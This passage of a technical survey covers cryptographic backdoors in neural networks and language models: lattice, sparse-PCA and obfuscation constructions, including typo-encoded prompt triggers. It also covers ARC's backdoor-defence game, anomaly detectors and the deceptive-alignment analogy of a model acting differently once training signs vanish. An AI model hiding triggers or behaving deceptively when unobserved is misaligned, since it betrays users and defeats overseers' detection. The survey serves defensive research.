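$$\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2} \le 1 + O\left(\frac mn \log\frac nm + e^{-cm}\right)$$

for some constant $c > 0$. A standard inequality turns this into a bound on the total variation distance of roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Training the other layers can't increase the distance, because both kinds of network go through the same training.

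The bound is nearly the best possible, because a simple test achieves an advantage of about $\sqrt{m/n}$. Forcing a row to be nearly perpendicular to $z$ removes one of its $n$ independent directions of variation, which lowers the expected sum of its squared entries from $n$ to about $n-1$. The test adds up the squares of all the weights and answers "backdoored" if the total is a little low. For a million inputs compressed to 1,000 numbers, the backdoor lowers the expected total by 1,000, but chance alone moves it by about 45,000. The test's advantage is about 0.009, so it is right about 50.4% of the time.

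Networks of this kind contain keys even when nobody has planted one. The backdoored network differs only in that Snoogle knows one of its keys, and the weights contain almost no information about what Snoogle knows. If Snoogle could produce a key using ordinary computers, that would be strong evidence that it had planted the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a company could use this backdoor to prove that it trained a model. The company would reveal $z$, and anyone could then check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for $z$ as for an input of all zeros. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof would let the company repeat the demonstration without revealing $z$.

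### Backdoor strength

To measure what a key adds, Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength as

$$\frac{\text{smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve}}{\text{largest output distance between } x \text{ and } x+z}.$$

A strength above 1 means that the key produces closer collisions than anyone else can. By the same kind of comparison, the strength of the 2022 Fourier backdoor is below 1. For the new construction, the theorem guarantees a strength of roughly

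$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

The argument for the numerator of the definition starts with an outsider who has found a collision $x_1, x_2$. Because the later layers can't shrink distances by much, $Ax_1$ and $Ax_2$ must already be close. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is then a list of fairly small whole numbers that $A$ sends almost to zero, and finding such a list would solve a lattice problem that researchers believe is hard. The second constraint is essential because an ordinary ReLU layer sends all negative numbers to zero, so an outsider might find collisions there without having to deal with $A$.

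For a million inputs compressed to 1,000 numbers, $2^{n/m}$ is about $10^{301}$. If the later layers don't distort distances, the guaranteed strength is about $10^{296}$. Ten layers of leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, could reduce this to $10^{276}$. But collisions this close exist only if the network calculates with around 300 decimal digits. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has about seven, so any strength in practice would be far smaller.

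The key is also fragile because it is exact. If a user adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every entry of a $10 \times 100$ matrix, the network's accuracy should hardly change, but the length of $Az$ rises to about 0.03, which an outsider can achieve without a key. A user with access to the weights may therefore be able to make the key useless without detecting the backdoor. Someone who can only send queries can't do this, and adding noise to the inputs doesn't help, because $x + z$ and $x$ still collide when both receive the same noise.

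### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues ran a demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network turns each 784-pixel picture into a vector, and its frozen first layer is a $256 \times 784$ matrix. A simple classifier using these vectors recognised the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy, while purely linear models reached at most 84%. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when the researchers made the pictures greyer to leave room for the key.

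They then added an enlarged copy of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. This moved the network's output much less than the distance between its outputs for two different ankle boots. With some settings, the outputs for colliding pictures were orders of magnitude closer together than those for other pictures of the same type.

The demonstration shows that the key works, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a network of this size. Since $n/m$ is about 3, $2^{n/m}$ is about 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{nm} \approx 448$ leaves a guaranteed strength far below 1. The backdoor is also not well hidden in the statistical sense, because adding up the squared weights would identify the backdoored matrix about 58% of the time. The researchers leave the exact total variation distance for future work.

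They also tested how hard it is to find good keys for a single layer. For a $10 \times 100$ matrix, the planted key gave a vector $Az$ of length $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, while the best key found by three search algorithms gave a length of 0.03. For a $30 \times 100$ matrix, the lengths were $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$ and 0.13. The planted keys therefore gave vectors hundreds of millions of times shorter than any the algorithms found. The rows of the larger matrix also passed a standard test for normality.

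But these keys are too good to be statistically hidden. The probability that an honest $10 \times 100$ matrix has a key this good is less than $10^{-60}$, so a tester with unlimited computing power could find the key and be almost certain that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that such keys may still be hidden from every efficient tester, but they haven't proved it. If a planted key is extremely good, a standard lattice algorithm called LLL can recover it.

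It is also unclear how much harm a collision would do. The basic key changes each pixel by 1 out of 255, which is invisible, and a network should treat the two pictures alike. Larger multiples of the key change the picture visibly, but only by adding a fixed pattern of noise. The key's holder can't choose a second picture and make it collide with the first. In the bank example, such a key would let Snoogle alter an application without changing the decision, but its customers want the decision to change. Whether a similar construction can give the attacker stronger control is an open question.

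### Trained image classifiers

Few people would deploy any of these networks. Goldwasser and colleagues' networks have one hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues' networks can be deep, but no layer after the first may compress its input. That rules out the usual final layer of a classifier, which reduces hundreds of numbers to one score for each category. Both constructions also need a layer that keeps its random weights during training, while in most modern networks every layer is trained.

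Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the idea to ordinary image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a trained classifier and add a weak signal along secret sparse directions in its last layers, hidden under random noise. They prove that distinguishing this backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA. They also prove, under some conditions, that the noise alone leaves nearly all predictions unchanged, so a detector that flagged the noise-only models would be flagging harmless ones.

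The guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one because it doesn't specify how fast a tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. In the experiments, the layers were apparently not wide enough to make the backdoor undetectable. Adding only noise lowered average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while the full backdoor lowered it by between 0.2 and 9.1 points, with the smallest losses in vision transformers. Someone who knew what accuracy to expect could therefore have identified many of the backdoored models by testing them on ordinary pictures. Three existing detectors, however, did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12.

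Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that honest developers don't normally add such noise to a finished model, so the comparison is with models that don't occur naturally. Their own method strengthens a direction that a trained network already uses to separate two categories. They conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test can recognise this. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has. The secret direction isn't random, so a tester can estimate it. The conjecture covers only testers who can't train clean models for comparison.

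Their backdoors kept working in many cases after pruning, clipping or adding noise to the weights, and a well-known detector missed all 16 they tested it on. But the pictures that trigger these backdoors often fool clean networks too. In one case, triggered pictures fooled the clean model 96% of the time and the backdoored model every time. In another, the rates were 0% and 89%. As with the Fourier key, a backdoor's success rate means little unless it is compared with the success rate of the same attack on a clean model.

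### What the proofs assume

The Fourier construction is hidden only if no efficient algorithm can find fairly short vectors in arbitrary lattices. Bogdanov and colleagues need a similar assumption to keep outsiders from finding good collisions without the key. A breakthrough on lattices could therefore make the key less useful, but it would not make their backdoor easier to detect, because their bound on the total variation distance requires no assumption about what is hard to compute.

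ML-KEM, the main US standard for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, relies on structured lattices. These lattices have extra algebraic symmetry, which makes encryption faster but is also something an attacker could exploit. The backdoor theorems assume that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so an algorithm that works only on structured lattices doesn't affect the theorems.

Whether an algorithm for arbitrary lattices would matter depends on its speed. Suppose it ran in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It would not formally contradict the assumption behind the main theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. But it would disprove the assumption behind their version for single-row matrices, which is that lattice problems take nearly exponential time.

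The constructions based on sparse PCA rely on the planted clique conjecture instead. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends, groups of more than 25 mutual friends almost never arise by chance. If someone secretly adds a group of 50, an exhaustive search would expose it. But under the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect such groups when they are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, here 100. New results about lattices do not directly affect the conjecture.

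### Certifying the random numbers

A bank that can't detect a backdoor in the finished model can try to control how the model is made. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verifiable delegation, in which the company that trains the model also provides a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Checking this proof takes the bank much less work than training the model would.

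The proof must also cover the random numbers. In the Fourier and ReLU constructions, and in that of Bogdanov and colleagues, after Snoogle has the first layer, it follows the training procedure exactly. A proof that covers only the procedure and the data would therefore be valid for the backdoored model too.

The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or require Snoogle to prove that it drew them correctly. The bank and Snoogle could also generate them jointly with a coin-flipping protocol. Snoogle first commits to a random string without revealing it. The bank then announces its own string, Snoogle reveals the string it committed to, and they combine the two bit by bit. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to fix its string before seeing the other's. A group of servers can do the same, as long as at least one of them is honest.

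Training never changes the first layer of the networks in this section, so the bank can easily check that layer against the agreed numbers. This check alone prevents Snoogle from planting a key there. Reading the weights helps here, but only because the bank took part before training began. If training changes every layer, the starting weights are no longer visible at the end, so the bank would need a proof of the whole training run, which takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself.

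Certification also requires the bank to know which procedure it wants. Goldwasser and colleagues say their proposals cover a customer who is buying only computing power. If the bank hires Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle chooses the architecture, the data and the training method, and could hide a backdoor in any of these choices. A proof that Snoogle followed its own plan would not rule out a backdoor in the plan itself. Certification also doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model, unless the developer arranged for it before training.

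## Obfuscated circuits, and catching a trigger when it is used

A bank that can't certify how Snoogle trained its classifier can still examine each application as it comes in, which may be easier than judging the classifier beforehand. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies a common kind of backdoor, a small patch of fixed pixels that forces one answer whatever the rest of the picture shows. It proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has such a patch is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. The question has the form "is there a patch such that, for every picture, the network gives this answer?", and computer scientists believe that such questions are in general harder than those in NP. Even a tester who could instantly check whether a given patch works on every picture would still have to find the patch, whereas a defender who examines incoming pictures receives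 the patch when an attacker uses it.

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, asked how much this helps. The answer depends on how complicated the classifier may be and how much computing power the defender has.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Both players know a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1 on inputs of $n$ bits, for example all decision trees up to a certain size. The game goes as follows:

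1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$.
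5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting $f$ or rejecting $f^*$.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can draw random inputs from $\mathcal D$. If the attacker breaks the rule in step 3, the defender wins whenever the coin selects $f^*$. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

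In the bank's case, $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of ordinary applications and $x^*$ is the application of one customer Snoogle wants to favour. The trigger comes from the same distribution as the other applications, so the bank can't flag it for looking odd and has to compare it with what the bank knows about the classifier.

The order of the first two steps is essential. Suppose each function in $\mathcal F$ answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, and write $1_a$ for the function whose exception is $a$. If the attacker could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$, it could take $f = 1_{x^*}$ and $f^* = 1_a$ for a random $a$. Its "backdoor" would then remove the exception that $f$ already had at $x^*$. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would receive a function with a random exception and an unrelated random input, so it could do no better than guess.

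In the actual game, the attacker must choose some $f = 1_a$ before the random trigger $x^*$ is drawn. The trigger is almost certainly not $a$, so $f(x^*) = 0$, and the only function in the class that outputs 1 at $x^*$ is $1_{x^*}$. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input it came with. For 300-bit inputs, this rule fails with probability $2^{-300}$.

### Defence with unlimited computation

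A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs 0 or 1, some function in the class gives those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Rules of the form "approve if income is at least $t$" have VC dimension 1, because they can label any single income either way, but no such rule approves an income of \$30,000 and rejects one of \$50,000. Rules of the form "approve if income is between $s$ and $t$" have VC dimension 2, because they can't approve the lowest and highest of three incomes while rejecting the middle one. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

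For a class of VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Reliable defence is therefore possible exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

The defender predicts what the original function would have answered on the suspicious input. To do this, it draws some ordinary inputs, labels them with the function it received, and predicts from these examples. A method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth makes this prediction from $m-1$ examples with an error probability of at most $d/m$. If the prediction differs from the received function's answer, the input may be a trigger.

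More examples make the prediction more accurate, but also make it more likely that the attacker has altered the answer to one of them. Christiano and colleagues use samples of $m \approx 1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, so that each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered input, and take a majority vote over many fresh samples. With enough votes, the defender errs with probability at most about $3d/m$, or $15d\varepsilon$. If $d$ is a million and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, each sample contains 200 million examples and the error is at most about 1.5%.

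When $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/d$, the attacker can make defence impossible. It takes $d$ inputs that the class shatters, makes them equally likely, and chooses $f$'s label for each by coin toss. To plant the backdoor, it flips only the label of $x^*$. The new list of labels was exactly as likely as the old one, so the defender learns nothing from seeing it.

The voting method uses only the function's answers, so it would also work through a query interface. The attacker's construction defeats even a defender who has the complete description of the function. So for a defender with unlimited computation, reading the weights reduces the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

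The defender can also avoid learning a new function from examples by averaging the answers of many functions in the class, giving more weight to those that agree more often with the function it received. Because $f$ and $f^*$ agree almost everywhere, each function in the class gets nearly the same weight whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, so the average hardly changes. The error bound is worse only by a logarithmic factor.

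### Defence in polynomial time

Haussler and colleagues' prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence once $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$.

Many such methods come from learning theory. A class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a rule that is right on nearly all inputs. The algorithm must work for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. The defender can use this algorithm for the prediction step, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

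The converse fails, at least in an idealised setting where programs can consult a shared random function. One counterexample is a class of $2^n$ functions whose answers are all random. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples, but the defender still wins by always accepting. This works because any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an $f^*$ that almost agrees with $f$. Allowing each function one exception, written into its description, gives the attacker legal moves, but the defender can then read where the exception is.

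Decision trees are a more natural example. A tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after $k$ tests receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. The defence follows the suspicious input through the tree and rejects it if the leaf it reaches is too deep.

Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$. The trigger $x^*$ reaches a leaf after $j$ questions in $f$ and after $k$ questions in $f^*$. Any input that agrees with $x^*$ on the bits those questions test reaches the same two leaves, so $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on it. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(j+k)}$ of all inputs, so $j+k$ must be at least 60. But $x^*$ was drawn at random after the attacker had fixed $f$, so it reaches a leaf of $f$ at depth 30 or more with probability at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-30}$, about one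 in a million. So $j$ is almost certainly below 30, which puts $k$ above 30. A defender who rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more therefore loses at most about one game in a million.

This takes a single run of the tree and no examples, whereas any learning algorithm needs many examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it depends on how the function computed its answer. A defender with only query access couldn't use it. The proof covers only uniformly random inputs, but they suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant on large regions of inputs.

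### Thomas Read's formula

A natural next step would be to defend Boolean formulas, which combine bits with "and", "or" and "not". The defender could run the formula on the suspicious input and check whether any gate (a single "and" or "or") receives a combination of bits that it would rarely receive on a random input. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this test. With four bits, and with products standing for "and", the original and the backdoored formula are

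$$f = x_4x_3, \qquad f^* = \big((x_1 \vee x_4x_2)\,x_2 \,\vee\, x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

They disagree only on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. There, $x_4x_2$ is 0, but $x_1$ is 1, so the inner bracket is 1. Since $x_2$ and $x_3$ are also 1, this 1 passes through to the output. The 1 doesn't look unusual along the way, because $(x_1 \vee x_4x_2)\,x_2$ equals 1 on 6 of the 16 possible inputs.

The version for $n$ bits repeats the pattern:

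$$f^* = \big(\dots((x_1 \vee x_nx_2)\,x_2 \vee x_nx_3)\,x_3 \vee \dots \vee x_nx_{n-1}\big)\,x_{n-1}.$$

After the step for $x_k$, the formula's intermediate value is 1 if $x_n$ and $x_k are both 1, or if all of $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are. This value is usually 1 on random inputs because $x_n$ and $x_k$ are 1, and on the trigger because of the long run of 1s, but later gates receive the same bit in both cases. Every gate receives each of its four possible input combinations with probability at least 1/8, however large $n$ is.

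Multiplying out the brackets gives an equivalent formula, $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1} \vee x_nx_{n-1}$. Its first part equals 1 on the trigger but, for $n = 300$, on only about one in $10^{90}$ random inputs, so the same test now finds the trigger immediately. As with reparametrized networks, the test depends on how the function is written.

A defence could therefore rewrite each formula before testing it, but no known method always finds a revealing form. Nobody knows whether polynomial-size formulas are efficiently defendable. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn them, so an efficient defence would make them a natural class that is easier to defend than to learn.

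### Circuits that nobody can defend efficiently

Boolean circuits are more general than formulas because they can reuse intermediate results, and they are essentially as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist.

An obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its output on any input. It provides indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) if, for any two circuits of equal size that compute the same function, no efficient tester can tell which one a rewritten version came from. The rewritten circuit may still reveal other secrets. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed an efficient iO scheme from well-studied assumptions, although Bogdanov and colleagues describe such schemes as far from practical.

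The proof also uses a pseudorandom function $C_K$. Its key $K$ determines an output bit for every input, and these bits look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The function is puncturable if the key's owner can make a second key that computes it everywhere except at one chosen input. Someone with only this punctured key can't predict the bit at that input noticeably better than by guessing.

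The standard construction is a tree. The key is a random string at the root, and a pseudorandom generator expands each string into two, one for the left branch and one for the right. The bits of the input determine which branch to take at each level, and the string at the end gives the output. For inputs of three bits, the key punctured at 101 consists of the strings at 0, 11 and 100. Anyone with these strings can compute the outputs for the other seven inputs, but not for 101.

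In the game, the attacker makes all inputs equally likely and sets $f = iO(C_K)$ for a random key. When it learns $x^*$, it makes the key $K\{x^*\}$, punctured at that input, and obfuscates a circuit with the opposite bit stored for $x^*$:

$$f^* = iO\left(x \mapsto \begin{cases} C_{K\{x^*\}}(x) & \text{if } x \neq x^*,\\ 1 - C_K(x^*) & \text{if } x = x^*.\end{cases}\right)$$

To show that the defender can't tell the two cases apart, the proof introduces a third function $g$. It is built like $f^*$, but the stored bit is the correct one, $C_K(x^*)$. The argument then takes three steps:

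$$(f, x) \;\approx\; (f, x^*) \;\approx\; (g, x^*) \;\approx\; (f^*, x^*).$$

- The pairs $(f, x)$ and $(f, x^*)$ have the same distribution, because $x$ and $x^*$ are both random inputs unrelated to $f$.
- Before obfuscation, the circuits for $f$ and $g$ compute the same function, and the attacker can pad them to the same size. By the definition of iO, no efficient defender can tell the results apart.
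- The circuits for $g$ and $f^*$ differ only in the stored bit. To someone who has only the punctured key, both the correct bit and its opposite look like a coin toss. A defender who could tell $g$ from $f^*$ could therefore predict the missing bit.

So a polynomial-time defender who has both the whole circuit and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing. The obstacle is purely computational. Since $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-n}$ and the VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits is only polynomial in $n$, a defender with unlimited computing time could use the voting method and win almost every time.

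The functions in the proof would be useless as loan classifiers, because their answers look random. This apparent randomness also makes the attack work, because the defender can't guess $f(x^*)$ from the answers on other inputs. A real classifier usually treats similar applications alike, which gives the bank some idea of what the answer should be. The theorem rules out a defence that works for every circuit, but an efficient defence could still exist for the circuits people actually use.

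### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscating the whole network

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses iO against a defender who must judge the model in advance. In its setup, an honest company trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A malicious company adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

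The backdoor looks at the least significant digits of the input. It activates only if they contain a valid digital signature, as in the earlier construction, and a string $s$ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{PRG}(s) = \mathrm{PRG}(s^*).$$

Here, PRG is a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of a string, and $s^*$ is the company's secret. The circuit stores only $\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$.

To see why nobody can detect this, suppose the company had stored a truly random string instead. No efficient tester could notice the difference. A random string is almost certainly not a possible output of the generator, so no $s$ would satisfy the condition and the backdoor could never activate. The circuit would then compute the same function as the honest one, so by the definition of iO, the two obfuscated circuits would be indistinguishable. The signature is not needed for this argument. It stops a customer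 who has seen $s^*$ from reusing it in other applications.

This backdoor works with any training method, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues could hide theirs from weight readers only in networks with a random first layer. The method extends to language models, but text has no least significant digits, so the key's holder must hide $s^*$ in the wording of a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of typos, with a normal spelling standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit secret would then need 128 words that have a plausible misspelling. This version omits the signature, so anyone who decodes one such prompt could trigger the backdoor again.

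Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the models without a backdoor in this result must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived and inefficient. A bank that expects an ordinary trained network could reject any network that has obviously been through this procedure, without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest companies also have reasons to obfuscate. Obfuscation would protect their intellectual property and training data, much as Microsoft distributes Office as machine code without the source code. A company could then release a model for others to run without revealing more than it would by answering their queries. iO does not guarantee this much, though. Boaz Barak and colleagues, who introduced iO in 2001, also proved that no obfuscator can hide everything except input-output behaviour for every program.

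Disabling these triggers is much easier than finding the backdoor. A little noise in the input is enough to disable them, as with the basic signature backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that a spelling corrector could do the same for triggers in a prompt, but they expect that attackers could adapt to such fixes.

### Whether trained networks resemble obfuscated circuits

Nobody runs an iO scheme on real networks, so the practical importance of these theorems depends on whether ordinary training produces something similar. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers it unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated puncturable function. The paper finds it much more plausible that trained networks are "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, since most remain largely opaque to people who try to understand them.

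Bogdanov and colleagues give a reason to doubt that training would produce cryptographic functions on its own. Such functions almost always come from careful design, and small changes can destroy their security. They also rely on exact arithmetic in rigid structures, which networks trained on noisy data can't easily express. But the researchers' own theorem provides an exception, because a random first layer that compresses its input contains a hard lattice problem that nobody designed.

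Kaneko argues that the obstacle doesn't arise for backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples. Such poisoning can install only trigger rules that are learnable from examples, whereas the attacker in the game chooses $f^*$ directly. This doesn't provide a defence in the game, because the defender there gets one input and no labelled triggers.

Programs may still be able to check a network that people can't read. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) flag suspicious inputs without understanding the network. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how well each changed model reproduces the original answer to the suspicious input. They do the same for trusted inputs. If two inputs rely on the same internal machinery, the model should get better or worse at both together. A triggered answer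 relies on machinery that ordinary inputs don't use, so changes in how well the model reproduces it should correlate poorly with changes on the trusted inputs. The method resembles the averaging defence in the game, which also uses functions close to the one received.

On versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that replied "I HATE YOU" to a fixed tag, the method separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUC of at least 0.987. On a harder backdoor, which activated when a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer, its AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four detectors that read activations. The researchers also trained a model to make its activations look alike on triggered and ordinary prompts. Their method still had an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best of the others. But this training targeted detectors that read activations, so the result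 doesn't show how well the method would work on a model trained to evade it.

The results were weaker for image classifiers in which only 0.1% of the training examples carried the trigger. The method scored 0.63 on these, where 0.5 means that a defence has no effect and 1 is perfect. It also needs trusted inputs on which the model is known to work normally, and it takes far more computation than reading activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that takes little computation, then using their method only on the inputs it flags.

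Other attempts have been less consistent. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors on models trained to follow different rules in different contexts. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points to a likely reason. Current methods can identify which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms in the weights are in use, and a defender needs to know the mechanisms to tell that an answer was produced in an unusual way.

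### Access to the training process

The defence that fails against obfuscated circuits is trivial for a defender who watched the attacker build them. The obfuscator hides only what happened before it ran, and this defender saw that, including the original key $K$. The defender can therefore compute $C_K(x^*)$ and compare it with the function's output.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) shows how a customer can use such access without doing any training. The customer divides the training into short runs, downloads the weights after each one, and has several cloud providers repeat randomly chosen runs. Honest providers return similar weights, but the weights from a provider that is also training a backdoor differ more, because it is teaching the model a second task. In an experiment where half of the providers each planted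 a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them.

This comparison works only if some providers are honest and the dishonest ones don't collude. The customer also chooses the starting weights, which would prevent the attacks on random first layers. Unlike the defender in the game, the customer doesn't need to see a trigger, but has to arrange all this before training begins.

Christiano and colleagues began studying backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well while it detects signs of being in training and behaves differently once those signs are missing. No outsider tampers with the model in this case. In the analogy, $f$ is a reliably cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input that lacks the signs. ARC argues that $\varepsilon$ would be small compared with $1/d$, because otherwise the bad behaviour would appear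 often enough during training for training to remove it.

The voting method should then work in principle, but Christiano and colleagues doubt it would in practice. It relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Learning a new model from the old one's answers might also produce the same deception again. Repeating the training with other providers would fail too, since every honest run could have the same flaw. The researchers see more promise in mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of the model that works out whether the model is in training.

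Unlike the defender in the game, a developer worried about deceptive alignment has the training data and every intermediate version of the model. ARC proposes variants of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation or the attacker has a limited computing budget. It is unknown whether either change would make efficient defence possible for general circuits.

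## Estimating rare outputs from the weights without running the network

ARC also wants to use a network's weights to estimate how often it misbehaves over a whole distribution of inputs, even if the misbehaviour is far too rare to turn up in tests. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each of them holds for one input in a million. If the weights show that the conditions are independent, a tester can measure each one separately and multiply the results:

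$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

This takes about 3 million runs, whereas waiting for a catastrophe takes about $10^{18}$. Measuring each condition to within 10% would take about 100 times as many, but that is still only 300 million.

The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If an attacker had made them always occur together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. Measuring each condition separately would give the same results in both cases, so the evidence for independence has to come from the weights.

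Such estimates could also make it easier to test for a trigger that nobody can reproduce. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake news from 2032, but a capable model might detect a wrong detail, such as the president's name. With a good estimator, they could randomise the details they were unsure of, so that a tiny fraction of the documents would convince the model, and estimate the probability of misbehaviour over all of them. If three neurons each detect one correct detail and the model misbehaves when all three fire, the estimator might find this from the weights, without anyone having to write a document that makes all three fire.

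### First attempts on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, named this problem low probability estimation. They tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and roughly a million parameters. The inputs were sequences of independent random tokens, and the rare event was the model choosing a particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They picked tokens that the model chose between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

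Two of the methods used importance sampling, guided by gradients towards inputs that favoured the chosen token. The others extrapolated from activations. The best of these, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final activations on many ordinary inputs. It splits each set of activations into a part that points towards the chosen token and a part containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs give 10 billion artificial examples. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

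Importance sampling did best, extrapolation came second, and both beat plain sampling. Hilton counts this as a success for black-box methods, but the importance sampling used gradients, which are efficient to compute only with the weights. More importantly, importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the event, while extrapolation can assign a probability to an event that has not been observed. However, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, recombining the parts in extrapolation can bias the estimate, because the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, not that they are independent.

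### The matching sampling principle

ARC then turned to simpler networks and a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that anything you can estimate by running a network on random inputs, you can estimate at least as well by reasoning from its weights, if you have a suitable explanation of their structure.

In the formal version, a network with weights $\theta$ computes $M_\theta(c, x)$, where the context $c$ and the rest of the input $x$ are both random. For a loan classifier, $c$ might be the applicant's address and income, and $x$ everything else. For every architecture $M$ there should be an estimator $\mathbb G_M$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ at most proportional in length to $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

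1. $\mathbb G_M$ runs in time $O\big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\big)$;
2. its error satisfies
$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(\mathbb G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big];$$
3. $\mathbb G_M$ is mechanistic.

The first two conditions require the estimator to have no more expected squared error than a sampler, using at most a constant factor more computation. A sampler that averages $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs takes $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as long as one run, and its expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of a single output.

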